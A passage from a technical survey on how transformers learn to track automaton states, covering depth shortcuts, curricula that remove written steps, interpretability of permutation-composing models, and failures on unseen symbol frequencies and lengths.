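Sequences of length 100 are too short to distinguish a constant-depth solution from a logarithmic one. Most of the successful networks for the larger groups had at least the seven layers that the doubling scheme needs at that length. The general constant-depth construction doesn't help distinguish the two either, because its depth grows like $|Q|^2 \log |Q|$, which is already in the hundreds for the 12 states of A4, before any constant factors. A ten-layer network that succeeds on A4 could therefore be using either kind of solution.

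A trained transformer could be processing ten symbols per layer, which would not be a shortcut in the formal sense. Liu and colleagues say they did not try to distinguish constant from logarithmic depth.

The three-layer networks for D8 must have done something other than compose functions in pairs, because that covers at most eight symbols in three layers. They may have combined more than two blocks per layer, which eight attention heads would allow, or used averages over the whole input, as in the one-layer solution for parity.

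An experiment has to vary the sequence length to distinguish the doubling scheme from a constant-depth solution, because going from 100 to 10,000 symbols would add seven layers to the first and none to the second. Liu and colleagues had some success beyond length 100 on most tasks, but training became too unstable and expensive to continue. Merrill and Sabharwal also found that training directly on long sequences failed for A5, so they used a curriculum of sequences of length 2, then 4, then 8, and so on. They explain that until a network predicts the early states correctly, the later positions contribute mostly noise to the gradient.

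The logarithmic trend that they found concerns A5, for which the theory already predicts that depth must grow. Two other studies of non-solvable groups also found that depth limits the length a network can handle:

- He and colleagues measured how far into an A5 sequence a network stays correct. The answer was about 8 positions with two layers, 30 with four layers and 110 with eight, and for the two- and four-layer networks the limit stayed the same when the input got longer. The longest inputs had 128 symbols, so the last figure may reflect the end of the test more than the limit of the network.
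- *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) describes two-layer transformers trained on S5 sequences of at most 16 symbols, with a label at every position. They did not master the whole range, and a larger training budget brought little improvement. The doubling scheme would need four layers for 16 symbols.

The more telling test would use a solvable group in which order matters. He and colleagues included one, the combination of A4 with a counter modulo 5, which has 60 elements, the same number as A5. With 128 symbols, networks that answered in a single pass got the final product right a quarter of the time. Counting can only narrow the answer to four elements here, so a network that counted and then guessed among those four would have the same accuracy.

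He and colleagues conclude that training failed to find the shallow solution that theory provides. But their networks may have been too shallow to represent it, since they had four layers and the theory guarantees only some constant depth, which may well be larger. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, A4 alone took ten layers. Either way, the result shows that the existence of a constant-depth solution is a poor guide to what a network of ordinary size will learn.

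### Training with less information about the state

Labeling the state at every position provides a lot of supervision. Outside such experiments, training data often includes only some consequence of the state, or includes the state only occasionally. Liu and colleagues weakened the labels in both ways.

In the first experiment, the label revealed only part of the state. For S5, it was one of the five entries of the permutation. For the nine-cell gridworld, it was whether the current cell was at a wall, and for the counter modulo 4, whether the count was zero. The networks had eight layers (16 for S5), and the sequences had 40 symbols. On each task, the best of 25 runs reached between 99.6% and 100% accuracy, with S5 the lowest.

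A network that always answered "not zero" on the counter task would be right about 75% of the time, so 99.9% is about 25 percentage points above this trivial baseline.

One of the tasks was to recognise repetitions of the string "abab". Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal had reported in 2020 that small transformers fail on languages of this kind. Liu and colleagues suspect that partial labels made learning hard in those experiments. They reached 100% accuracy themselves, but learning was easy with a position code made of sine waves, which repeat as the string does, and difficult with one that grows along the sequence. In one version of the task the input was always "abababa…", so the answer depended only on position.

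In the second experiment, the labels were complete, but each position had one only with some probability. On parity, the transformers and an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, both kept their accuracy as the labels became sparser. On S5, the LSTM stayed perfect, while the transformers' accuracy dropped substantially. The sequences and networks were the same as before, so the drop reflects the difficulty of learning, not a limit on what a transformer can represent.

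The extreme case is a single label for the final state. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, searched for the smallest training set from which a six-layer transformer could learn to add numbers modulo $m$. They counted a size as sufficient if at least one of 15 runs succeeded. These are their results for parity, on sequences of one fixed length:

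| Sequence length | Transformer, label at every position | Transformer, final label only | LSTM, final label only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 19 | 14 |
| 10 | 121 | 364 | 101 |
| 20 | 644 | not learned | 252 |
| 30 | about 1,200 | not learned | 309 |

When trained on just the final label, transformers succeeded only on very short inputs, and with modulus 5 they already failed at length 10. Even with a label at every position, they needed more data as length increased. One reason the final label is not enough may be the effect that Merrill and Sabharwal describe. The first few states depend on only a few symbols, so labels at those positions give the network easy problems to solve before it can make progress on the hard ones, and the final label alone doesn't provide these.

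### Reaching a shallow solution by removing written steps

Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, found a way to train shallow networks that answer with the final state alone. They first trained on sequences that list every intermediate state as text after the input, so the network only had to learn single transitions. Then they removed the written states one at a time, starting with the first, until the network had to give the final state immediately. Other researchers had devised this curriculum for arithmetic.

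The experiments used modular counters and the permutations of three objects, with 15 to 25 steps and four-layer networks. Training directly on the final state failed. The curriculum often produced networks with more than 95% accuracy on new sequences, and it could succeed even with one layer. Almost every run ended either at high accuracy or at chance.

The results suggest that such a network does not move the written steps into its layers one after another. Tsilivis and colleagues compared networks with about the same number of parameters but different shapes on the counter modulo 7 over 25 steps. Wide networks succeeded more often than deep ones, and networks with 25 layers, one for each step, did not do well.

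Counters with a prime modulus were harder to learn this way, and those modulo 11 and 13 failed more often than those modulo 14, 15 and 16. Tsilivis and colleagues conjecture that this is related to a construction in which the MLP width depends on the sum of the prime-power factors of the modulus. For 12 that sum is $4 + 3 = 7$, because a network can count modulo 4 and modulo 3 separately and combine the results, while for 11 it is 11. Liu and colleagues, who trained with a label at every position and no curriculum, did not find the same pattern. The prime moduli 5 and 7 were among the easiest in their experiments.

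Tsilivis and colleagues also proved that their curriculum works in a simplified case. The input has $d$ random bits, and the target is the parity of $k$ of them, but the learner doesn't know which $k$. Identifying those bits from final answers alone is a classic hard problem, and gradient-based methods are not expected to solve it efficiently. The written steps are the partial parities $z_1, \dots, z_k$, where $z_t$ is the parity of the first $t$ relevant bits.

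The network in the proof has one layer, and its output at position $i$ is

$$f_W(a)_i = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j \le i} W_{ij}\, a_j\Big).$$

Here $a_j$ is the $j$-th bit in the sequence (input bits first, then written steps) and $W$ holds the learned weights. The function $\sigma$ is a zigzag that equals 0 at even whole numbers and 1 at odd ones.

In the first phase, the output at the end of the input has to equal $z_1$, a single input bit, so training puts a weight on that bit. The second phase removes $z_1$ from the text and trains the network to output $z_2$ in the same place. The weight on the first bit is already there, so training only has to add a weight on one more. Each later phase adds one bit in the same way. After $k$ phases, the weights select exactly the $k$ relevant bits, and the network outputs their parity in one pass for every possible input. The running time is polynomial in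 $d$.

The theorem shows how a sequence of easy problems can lead gradient descent to a shallow solution that it would be very unlikely to find directly. The network in the theorem has a zigzag function that computes the remainder modulo 2 from the start, but in an ordinary transformer, like those of Liu and colleagues, the MLP has to learn that function from examples. Tsilivis and colleagues think this difference is the main reason why their trained networks, unlike the one in the theorem, were often wrong on inputs drawn from a different distribution.

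## What do the trained networks compute inside?

A network that outputs 99% of the states correctly might be doubling its window in each layer, counting symbols, or doing something that no proof describes. Researchers have to look inside the network to find out which. The easiest things to examine are attention patterns, which record how much weight each position gives to every earlier one. They show where information comes from, but not what the network does with it. Researchers can also train a probe, a small and usually linear classifier, to predict some quantity, such as the current state, from the network's internal vectors (its activations) at one layer. If the probe is accurate on new inputs, the activations contain that quantity, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers can use activation patching, in which they run the network on one input, replace some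 of its activations with those from another input, and check whether the output changes as they predicted.

Probes also need a baseline, because even a transformer with random weights mixes information about the input into its activations. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026), a benchmark for testing claims that a network represents states, includes an untrained transformer for comparison.

### Wall detectors in the gridworld

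Liu and colleagues proved that the gridworld has a two-layer solution for any number of cells $n$ and any input length, if the network can take a maximum over positions as well as an average. The first layer adds up the moves, counting R as +1 and L as −1 and ignoring the walls. The second layer finds the last time the walk was at a wall. No wall has blocked a move since then, so the current cell is that wall's cell plus the change in the total.

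The totals alone reveal when the walk is at a wall. Suppose the total is $n-1$ higher than at some earlier moment and has not been higher in between. Then the walk is at the right wall, whichever cell it occupied at that earlier moment. The mirror image of this rule detects the left wall. On four cells, the input R, R, L, L, L, R gives the totals 1, 2, 1, 0, −1, 0. The fifth total is three below the second, with nothing lower in between, so the walk is in cell 1 after five moves. The sixth move adds one, which gives cell 2. (For a walk that starts in cell 1, $n-1$ imaginary L moves in front of the input make the rule catch every visit to a wall.)

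Liu and colleagues looked for these two steps in a four-layer network trained on nine cells. In the first layer, attention was spread evenly over all earlier positions, as a running sum requires. In the fourth layer, some heads put high weight on positions where the walk was at the left end, and others on positions where it was at the right end. When processing later positions, these heads gave no weight to anything before the wall visit. The paper shows the attention patterns of all eight fourth-layer heads for two randomly chosen sequences of 128 moves, and the high weights lined up with wall visits in many cases, though not all.

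This is a good match for a step that few people would guess without the proof. But the match rests only on attention patterns, and Liu and colleagues did not overwrite anything to check that the network relies on these heads. The trained network also had twice as many layers as the construction needs. They do not claim a match with their proofs, and they managed to interpret only a few simple models.

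### Four candidate algorithms for permutations

Li and colleagues combined all three methods. Most of their experiments started from Pythia-160M, a small language model pretrained on general text. They generated a million random sequences of 100 permutations, of either three or five objects. They fine-tuned the model on 90% of the sequences to output the state after every permutation, and kept the rest for analysis.

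Before looking inside the networks, the researchers wrote down four algorithms that a transformer might use and worked out what each would look like from outside. One is the doubling scheme, which they call the associative algorithm. Another, the parity-associative algorithm, is their own proposal and uses a property of permutations also called parity. A permutation is even or odd according to the number of swaps needed to produce it. The parity of a state is the number of odd permutations so far, modulo 2, so tracking it is the same task that the parity automaton performs. Knowing the parity rules out half of the states, which is three of the six for three objects and 60 of the 120 for five. The parity-associative algorithm then computes the remaining information by doubling.

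The algorithms differ in how early a probe could read the states. For 100 permutations, their rules imply roughly these numbers:

| Algorithm | States a probe can read after layer 3 | After layer 6 | Parity of the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential, one state per layer | 3 | 6 | no earlier than the state |
| Constant depth | all, after some fixed layer | all, after some fixed layer | also after a fixed layer |
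| Associative (doubling) | 8 | 64 | no earlier than the state |
| Parity-associative | 8 | 64 | all 100 positions, early |

A constant-depth algorithm for composing permutations is known only for three objects. Like the algorithm for D8, the symmetries of a square, it tracks a parity and a count of rotations, but it counts the rotations modulo 3. For five objects, a constant-depth algorithm almost certainly does not exist.

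For the patching test, Li and colleagues took a "clean" sequence and a "corrupted" one that differed only in the first permutation, which gave a different final state. They ran the model on the corrupted sequence but restored the clean activations for all positions up to $t$ at one layer. Let LD be the log-probability of the clean answer minus that of the corrupted answer. The effect of the restoration is then

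$$\mathrm{NLD} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}},$$

which is 1 if the model returns fully to the clean answer and 0 if nothing changes.

Under the doubling scheme, the prefix that has to be restored gets longer with depth. With 64 permutations, the last position gets the composition of the first 32 from position 32 in the final layer. Just before that layer, restoring positions 1 to 31 has no effect, but also restoring position 32 recovers the clean answer. The threshold is position 16 one layer earlier and position 8 the layer before that.

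### What the models turned out to do

Every model that Li and colleagues analysed in this way matched either the associative or the parity-associative pattern. The order of the training data alone could determine which pattern a model matched. They found no sign of a sequential algorithm, or of a constant-depth one even for three objects.

In both types of model, the accuracy of the state probe grew roughly exponentially with depth. In parity-associative models, the parity probe was accurate from early layers on, whereas in associative models a linear probe could read the parity only at the last layer or not at all. Around the second layer of a three-object parity-associative model, the state probe gave the correct state a probability of about one third, as expected if the model had narrowed six states down to three. The two tests always agreed on a model's type.

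Patching showed that parity-associative models use the parity. Li and colleagues separated pairs of sequences whose final states had the same parity from pairs with opposite parities. For same-parity pairs, both types of model showed the growing threshold of the doubling scheme. For opposite-parity pairs, only the associative models did. In the parity-associative models, from about layers 3 to 5 on, restoring part of the prefix moved the models only partway back to the clean answer. They recovered some features of the correct state but kept the wrong parity, because the last position had already computed it.

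The attention patterns fit this account. In the first few layers of parity-associative models, some heads attend almost only to odd permutations, as counting them requires. Li and colleagues scored every head by the share of sequence lengths at which it gave significantly more weight to odd permutations than to even ones. The best heads scored 90.1% in a three-object model and 83.6% in a five-object model. In associative models, no head scored above 5.9%. The strongest attention links in those models formed a tree that reached further back in each layer. Some branches were redundant or crossed each other, possibly because several trees overlap, one for each output position.

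The rest of the state, which parity does not determine, has a less tidy representation. In three-object models of the parity-associative type, the six states form a triangular prism in activation space, with parity along one axis and three pairs of states around it. Which states formed a pair differed from model to model. In a five-object model the structure was only partly clear, with four clusters that depended on the first object's position. Li and colleagues do not specify how the models combine this information, but suspect that they use a brittle rule, perhaps based on memorised cases.

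For three objects, no rule can combine the non-parity parts of two permutations without also using their parities, because an odd permutation reverses the direction of the rotations that come after it. A network that separates parity from the rest therefore has to recombine them at every composition, a difficulty that a network storing whole permutations avoids.

### Generalization and the choice of algorithm

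The two types also behave differently on longer inputs. Li and colleagues recorded the input length at which accuracy fell below 98%, for the full state and for its parity. Accuracy stayed high up to about the training length and then dropped steeply. In associative models, state and parity accuracy fell at the same length. In parity-associative models, parity stayed accurate at longer lengths than the state did, and state accuracy tended to fall at shorter lengths than in associative models.

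A model's type shows early in training. Associative models improved on parity and state at the same time. Parity-associative models first learned parity over the full length of 100 and only then started to get the states right. They also tended to converge more slowly and to a higher final loss. Li and colleagues trained five GPT-2 models on sequences of 10 permutations, then 25, 50 and 100. At length 25, all five were perfect on both parity and state. At length 50, two became associative and three parity-associative.

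Model size hardly mattered. Architecture and starting weights did:

- GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two types, with or without earlier training on text.
- Pythia models tended to become associative if they had learned from text first, and parity-associative if they started from random weights.
- Training a model first to predict only the parity made it parity-associative. This worked even for pretrained Pythia models, which otherwise became associative.
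- Training randomly initialised models first to predict the next symbol in sequences with some statistical structure always made them associative. The same exercise on purely random sequences had no effect.

The last two findings show that the outcome depends on what the network has already learned as well as on what it can represent. They also suggest a practical use, since researchers can steer a model toward the associative type, which generalizes better. It is less clear why a next-symbol task on six arbitrary symbols would favour doubling.

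Li and colleagues stress that the patterns they looked for are necessary for each algorithm but not sufficient. For instance, doubling produces an exponential curve, but so would merging three blocks per layer. The experiments are much stronger evidence against the sequential algorithm than for the exact steps of the others.

### Skipped steps in chains of equations

Three years earlier, *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO* (Zhang, Backurs and colleagues, 2022) had reported that transformers skip steps in chains of group operations. In the LEGO task ("Learning Equality and Group Operations"), the model gets a list of short equations in random order, such as a=+1; d=−c; b=−a; c=b, and has to give the value of every variable. The obvious method is to follow the chain from a to b, c and d. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) explains that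 this is state tracking, with the signs as input symbols and the values as states.

Zhang and colleagues trained two 12-layer models, BERT and ALBERT, on chains of 12 variables. BERT has different weights in each layer, while ALBERT applies one layer 12 times. Starting from random weights, both learned the last variable in the chain earlier than almost all the others. A model can identify the last variable without following the chain, because it is the only one that appears just once. Its value is +1 if the number of minus signs in the whole input is even and −1 if it is odd. The example has two minus signs, so d is +1.

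This rule gives the right answer for every input of this form, so it is a shortcut in the depth sense, but it fails if the input repeats an equation or contains a second chain. Zhang and colleagues say only that the models "perhaps" count minus signs, and their evidence is the order in which the accuracies rose, not an analysis of the activations. They did measure the downside of learning the last variable early. Models trained on the first five variables and the last one did worse on the untrained variables in between than models trained on the first five alone, despite having more information.

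Probes suggested that ALBERT handles the rest of the chain in a more step-by-step way. Zhang and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to read each variable's value. The number of variables a probe could read grew close to linearly with depth in ALBERT, and less so in BERT. The ALBERT result is consistent with a network that repeats one operation, and is the closest match to the sequential algorithm in these studies. But the depth needed for 12 variables appeared to grow more slowly than the chain, and some 12-layer models did very well on chains of 20 variables, which a model that resolves one variable per layer could not do.

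A pretrained BERT did not show the early jump on the last variable. Zhang and colleagues traced much of its advantage to two kinds of attention head, one that links occurrences of the same symbol anywhere in the input and one that links neighbouring symbols. When they trained heads of a fresh BERT to imitate these patterns on random data rather than text, the model recovered much of the benefit and avoided the shortcut.

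### Recent work on other tasks

More recent studies have examined the internals of transformers trained on related problems, with mixed success. In a few cases they have explained what information the network needs but not how it computes the answer.

Grigsby, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Transformers Learn the Language of Coxeter Groups?*, trained a one-layer transformer with four heads on the symmetries of a tiling of the plane by equilateral triangles. Three reflections generate this group, so each symmetry can be written as a word in an alphabet of three letters. The group is infinite, but a finite automaton can process its words. For each prefix of a word, the network had to output which letters could come first in a shortest word for the same symmetry, or, in another version of the task, which could come last.

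In the first-letter task, the network attended mostly to the beginning of the word. When Grigsby and colleagues hid all but the first five letters, accuracy stayed high. This led them to prove that the first six letters of a word in a standard form always determine the answer. In the last-letter task, the final position attended mainly to positions an even number of steps away, which led to a second theorem.

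In this case the attention pattern suggested new mathematics. The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look, because only 2% of the test prefixes in the main run were unseen. The network was right on all of these, and also on all 7,335 unseen prefixes in a harder split, where they made up 16.3% of the total. When the words were random instead of in standard form, accuracy began to fall at length 5. Grigsby and colleagues did not look for the known automaton inside the network, and name this as future work.

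Researchers also disagree about how networks trained to multiply two elements of a finite group do it. Chughtai and colleagues proposed in 2023 that these networks use the group's matrix representations, while Stander and colleagues proposed in 2024 that they use quotient groups instead. Multiplying two elements is the smallest case of composition, so this disagreement is a reason for caution when interpreting networks that compose a hundred.

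In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary language models track states in plain English the way Li and colleagues found for permutations. Each text describes seven boxes, then objects being put in, removed or moved, and the model must say what one box contains. They trained probes on CodeLlama-13B, a model for computer code, at the last word before the answer. Probes trained to read the location of every object were right less than 30% of the time for objects mentioned in the text (chance is about 12%). Probes trained to read only which objects were in the box in question were close to 90% accurate, against 50% for chance.

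The model therefore does not keep track of what is in every box as it reads. Tang and colleagues also looked in earlier layers for earlier contents of the queried box, which would indicate step-by-step updating, and found none. The model seems to collect the relevant facts all at once when the question arrives. It handles removal by attaching a kind of tag that suppresses the object's name everywhere. This method is fragile, and Tang and colleagues predicted and then observed errors that it causes.

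Tang and colleagues suspect that the results differ from those for permutations because the text names the objects and boxes directly, so the model can look them up. The automaton view supports this, since whether the watch is in box 1 usually depends only on the last sentence that put it there or took it away, as with the memory unit. With permutations, every earlier one affects the result, so the model can't rely on the last one alone. All of these models answer in a single pass, whereas *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) studies models that write out intermediate states.

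### Which constructions have turned up

The doubling scheme has the best support, with evidence from probes, patching and attention patterns in models trained on permutations of three and five objects. Attention patterns also support the gridworld construction, but no interventions have tested it. The evidence that networks solve parity by counting comes mainly from their errors on unusual inputs, although Li and colleagues found heads that attend to odd permutations and so do part of such a count within a larger task.

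The full constant-depth construction for solvable groups has not been observed in trained networks. For permutations of three objects, the parity-associative models carry out its first step, computing the parity in a few layers. The next step would be a count modulo 3, which also needs only constant depth, but the models used doubling instead. For five objects, doubling after the parity is expected in theory, because the even permutations that remain once the parity is known form the group A5, which is not solvable.

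Training may still find constant-depth solutions. Pythia-160M has 12 layers, more than doubling requires for 100 symbols, so these models did not require a shallower solution. Some of the networks trained by Liu and colleagues had too few layers for doubling, including the three-layer ones for D8. Their closest task to this one is the symmetries of a triangle, which form the same group as the permutations of three objects. On that task, the best five-layer network, also too shallow for doubling, was right on essentially all states at length 100. The comparison is not exact, because its input used two distinct symbols and the permutation models' input used six. Probing such a five-layer network for a running count modulo 3 would directly test for the constant-depth construction.

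## Why do the learned solutions fail on other symbol frequencies and lengths?

Almost all the accuracies so far were measured on test sequences that resemble the training sequences in length and symbol frequency. An automaton's transition rule depends on neither, so an exact simulator would score the same if both changed. Liu and colleagues changed them one at a time and found that transformers lose accuracy but a recurrent network does not.

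### Parity with more or fewer 1s

In one experiment, eight-layer transformers were trained to compute the parity of 40 bits, with a label at every position. Each training bit was 1 with probability one half. The test sequences were also 40 bits long, but the probability of a 1 ranged from 0.05 to 0.95. The transformers' accuracy, averaged over 25 training runs, fell steeply as this probability moved away from one half. A one-layer LSTM stayed perfectly accurate throughout, as did a transformer that wrote out every intermediate state and favoured nearby positions.

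The one-layer construction for parity suggests why the learned solutions fail. Its MLP looks up the remainder when the number of 1s is divided by 2. An MLP that has learned from examples that counts of 20 and 22 give 0 and a count of 21 gives 1 may still give the wrong remainder for 38.

Training rarely includes such counts. The chance of 36 or more 1s among 40 fair bits is

$$\frac{\binom{40}{36}+\binom{40}{37}+\binom{40}{38}+\binom{40}{39}+\binom{40}{40}}{2^{40}} = \frac{102{,}091}{2^{40}} \approx 9.3 \times 10^{-8},$$

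or about 9 in 100 million. Five million training sequences, the most that Liu and colleagues used for any task, would contain fewer than one of these on average. When the probability of a 1 is 0.95, about 95% of the test sequences have at least 36.

Liu and colleagues checked this explanation by measuring accuracy separately for each number of 1s in the sequence, with the 1s placed at random. As they expected, accuracy fell as the number moved away from 20. But it fell further for low numbers than for high ones. This is odd if the MLP simply stores one remainder per count, because every training sequence passes through low counts near its start, whereas a count of 38 almost never occurs.

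One suggested explanation is that the network learns a link between the count of 1s and the position. In training, a count of 2 occurs at position 4 in 37.5% of sequences, but at position 40 in only about 7 of every 10 billion. A test sequence with only two 1s therefore contains combinations of count and position that never appeared in training. Training with randomly shifted position numbers, which break the link, significantly improved accuracy at low counts, supporting this explanation.

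The construction makes such a link likely because the MLP has to combine the proportion of 1s with the position to find the remainder. This explains why low counts fail, but not why they fail more than high counts. With fair bits, a count of 4 and a count of 36 are equally rare at position 40, so the difference must have another cause.

### Variables other than the state

Liu and colleagues see the count as one example of a general weakness. A network that doesn't update the state step by step may compute some other intermediate variable instead, and its answers are then reliable only for the values of that variable that the training data covered.

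For parity, the state has two values at any length, but the number of 1s can be anything from 0 to $T$. In five million sequences of length 40, with 0 and 1 equally likely, the final counts range from roughly 5 to 35, or 31 of the 41 possible values. At length 100 they range from roughly 25 to 75, about half of the possible values. The gridworld construction also depends on the running total of moves, which grows with the input.

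A network that tracks only the state doesn't have this problem. Parity has two states and two symbols, so there are four transitions to learn, and nearly every training sequence includes all of them many times. LSTMs could also count, but the perfect scores of these LSTMs suggest that they did not rely on a count.

A parity network that has learned the remainder only for common counts uses a depth shortcut that is also a statistical shortcut. Other depth shortcuts may be less fragile. For parity, the intermediate variables in the doubling scheme take only two values, "keep" and "flip", however many 1s the input has. Liu and colleagues suggest that this construction could help find shortcuts that still work when the distribution changes.

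### Longer sequences

In a second test, Liu and colleagues kept the bits fair and varied the sequence length from 8 to 128, again after training at length 40. They ran the same length test on sequences with two types of brackets nested up to four deep. The LSTM was perfect at every length on both tasks, but the transformers' accuracy dropped sharply beyond length 40.

The size of such a drop depends on the accuracy measure. Later symbols cannot affect earlier outputs in these networks, so the first 40 positions of a longer sequence look just like training data. A parity network that was perfect on those positions and at chance on the rest would still output about 66% of the states correctly at length 128.

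Longer parity sequences differ from the training data in three ways:

- The position numbers above 40 are new. Training with randomly shifted position numbers covers them, and this improved accuracy on longer sequences but did not make it perfect.
- The counts are new. At position 128 the count is about 64 on average and almost always above 40, the highest count possible in training.
- Neighbouring counts are harder to tell apart. One more 1 changes the proportion by 0.025 at position 40 but by less than 0.008 at position 128, so the MLP has to respond to finer differences.

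The bracket task does not involve parity, so a missing remainder cannot explain the failure there. Its state depends on finding the right earlier bracket, which is closer to what the memory unit does.

### Attention glitches

For the memory unit, attention has to find one position, the latest "write", and copy its value. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) tested how reliably transformers do this in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*. Each input is a series of instructions, w (write), r (read) or i (ignore), each followed by a bit. The model has to predict the bit after every r, which must equal the bit after the most recent w. In "w 0 i 1 i 0 r 0", the last bit has to be 0.

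A transformer with two layers and one head per layer can do this exactly. The first layer attaches each bit to its instruction, and the second finds the latest write.

Liu and colleagues trained on sequences of 512 symbols, or 256 pairs, in which 80% of the instructions were "ignore" and the rest were divided equally between reads and writes. They tested on new sequences of the same kind and on two kinds that are very rare in training:

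| Test set | Share of "ignore" | Average writes per sequence | Chance that a late read has no write in the 100 instructions before it | Reads tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 80% | 26 | 0.003% | 26,508 |
| Sparse | 98% | 3.5 | 37% | 353,875 |
| Dense | 10% | 115 | practically 0 | 345,781 |

Apart from a few runs that did not converge, the transformers made no errors on the first test set. On the other two, they made scattered errors, which Liu and colleagues call attention glitches. The error rate varied widely between runs and within the same run. Changing only the starting weights or only the order of the training data affected it. Most answers on sparse sequences were still correct, and the errors occurred at many distances between the read and the last write.

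The standard transformer in the experiments had six layers and 19 million parameters. An LSTM with 133,000 parameters, trained for a twentieth as many steps, made no errors on the sparse and dense sets in any of 100 runs.

Liu and colleagues count any accuracy below 100% as a failure because many automata contain memory units. A cascade of these units, whose depth does not grow with the input, can simulate every automaton whose monoid contains no groups, including the gridworld. If a computation uses 100 memory lookups and each fails independently once in 1,000 cases, about 10% of computations contain an error.

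### The fixes they tried

They trained 10,625 transformers in search of a fix, with at least 25 runs for each setting they compared. What helped on sparse sequences often did not help on dense ones:

- More training, with either new or repeated data, reduced errors on sparse sequences but increased them on dense ones.
- Network size had no consistent effect, from 46,000 to 101 million parameters.
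- Randomly switching off half of the embedding entries during training reduced the sparse errors by a factor of about 100.
- Position codes that stay fixed during training helped most on dense sequences and had no clear benefit on sparse ones.
- An extra training loss that rewards concentrated attention, which they call attention sharpening, reduced errors by about a factor of ten.

The best models combined several of these measures, but still made errors.

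Training on the rare sequences themselves worked far better than anything else. Liu and colleagues used an equal mixture of ordinary, sparse and dense sequences, and 6 of 25 runs made no errors on any of the test sets. The other 19 runs still made some, even though the training data covered all three kinds of test sequence, so the paper's conclusion that training on such data works "perfectly" is too strong.

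They also tested language models of the time on an English version of the task, in which Alice turns a light on or off and Bob eats fruit in between. The larger models could do it, but accuracy fell as the text got longer. They hypothesized, but did not test, that glitches like these cause some of the errors in which a language model contradicts its own context. The 2026 benchmark of variable assignments found that recent commercial models did well on programs that only overwrite variables, so simple lookups may be much less of a problem at that scale.

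### Diluted and misdirected attention

Looking only at a fixed number of recent symbols would not account for all of the transformers' results. It would explain errors on long gaps, but the transformers also make errors on dense sequences, where gaps are very short, and many of their answers over very long gaps are correct.

Liu and colleagues offer two more specific explanations. The first is that softmax attention becomes diluted as the sequence gets longer. Suppose the right position has a score $g$ higher than each of $n$ other positions, which all have equal scores. Its weight is then

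$$\alpha = \frac{e^{g}}{e^{g} + n}.$$

With a gap of $g = 5$, $e^g$ is about 148, so the right position gets 79% of the weight among 40 distractors but only 13% among 1,000. To keep 99% of the weight, the gap has to be about 8.3 among 40 distractors and 11.5 among 1,000. The required gap grows only with the logarithm of $n$, but trained weights are fixed, and training on short sequences doesn't make the gap larger than those sequences need.

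A weight of 13% doesn't necessarily produce a wrong answer. If the distractors add nothing to the average, the right value is scaled to 13% of its full strength, and a later layer could in principle still decode it. But that layer may never have been trained on such a weak signal.

The second explanation applies even when attention is sharp. The network has to prefer writes to other symbols and later writes to earlier ones. Suppose that it adds these preferences, so that position $j$ has the score

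$$s_j = a \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{symbol } j \text{ is a write}] + b\,j.$$

Suppose attention scores each symbol as $b$ times its position, plus $a$ if the symbol is a write. With $a = 10$ and $b = 0.02$, a "do nothing" symbol 800 places after the last write scores 6 points more than the write, so attention goes to a symbol that contains no information. The scores of two adjacent writes differ by only 0.02, so they get almost equal weight. A larger $b$ separates adjacent writes but also raises the scores of later "do nothing" symbols relative to the last write. The rule works only if $b$ is large enough to separate adjacent writes and $a$ is larger than $b$ times the longest gap after a write.

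Under this simple rule, a fix for sparse sequences can hurt performance on dense ones, and vice versa. Similarly, Liu and colleagues prove that in one-layer models with position codes that grow along the sequence, even hard attention can pick the wrong position unless the weights satisfy an exact orthogonality condition.

A one-layer model with sharpened attention was trained on the memory unit with sequences of 500 symbols, half of them writes, and tested on 834 symbols with only two writes. Early positions attended correctly to the latest write. At later positions, attention drifted away from it, and the last positions attended entirely to recent symbols that contained no information. Sharpening therefore solves the dilution problem, but attention can still concentrate on the wrong symbols.

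### How much data each length needs

A network may also fail on new lengths because it has learned a separate solution for each length. Ebrahimi and colleagues looked for signs of this in how much training data a network needs. Their results for fixed lengths, described above, show that the transformer's needs grow with length. They also trained on mixed lengths, drawn uniformly from 2 up to a maximum, with a label at every position. These are the smallest training sets from which at least one of 15 runs learned parity:

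| Maximum length | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27 | 4 |
| 10 | 313 | 4 |
| 20 | about 2,000 | 2 |
| 30 | about 11,700 | 2 |

For addition modulo 5, the transformer needed 671 sequences for lengths up to 5 and about two million for lengths up to 20. For lengths up to 30, it failed even with 16 million. The LSTM needed fewer sequences as the maximum length increased, from 153 at length 5 to 47 at length 30. Addition modulo 5 has only 25 transitions, and a longer sequence contains more of them.

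To measure how much a network reuses across lengths, Ebrahimi and colleagues define the sharing factor

$$\kappa = \frac{\sum_{n=2}^{L} N_n^*}{N_{\text{joint}}^*}.$$

Here $N_n^*$ is the smallest number of sequences a network needs to learn length $n$ alone, and $N_{\text{joint}}^*$ is the smallest number it needs to learn all lengths from 2 to $L$ together. A factor well above 1 means that data for one length helps the network learn others. A factor near 1 suggests separate solutions, and a factor below 1 suggests that the solutions compete for the network's capacity.

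For addition modulo 5 with lengths up to 10, the transformer's factor was about 1 or lower in all three label formats tested. The LSTM's factor was well above 1, both with a label at every position and with only a final label. The pattern was the same for permutations of five objects.

The transformer's lowest value, 0.28, came from a format in which the model reads the whole input and then writes the running sums one by one. The model needed about 30 sequences to learn length 5 or length 10 alone, but 1,100 to learn all lengths up to 10 together. The format may explain this better than competition for capacity does. The next input symbol the model needs is always $n$ places back, where $n$ is the input length. The model can learn a constant distance if the length is fixed, but with mixed lengths it has to find the distance for each input.

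In the other formats too, $\kappa$ can be somewhat below 1 without competition. When lengths are drawn uniformly, only one in $L-1$ sequences has the hardest length, so a network with completely separate solutions would need about $L-1$ times as much data in total as that length needs alone. If longer sequences need more data, this total is larger than the sum of what each length needs separately, so $\kappa$ falls below 1.

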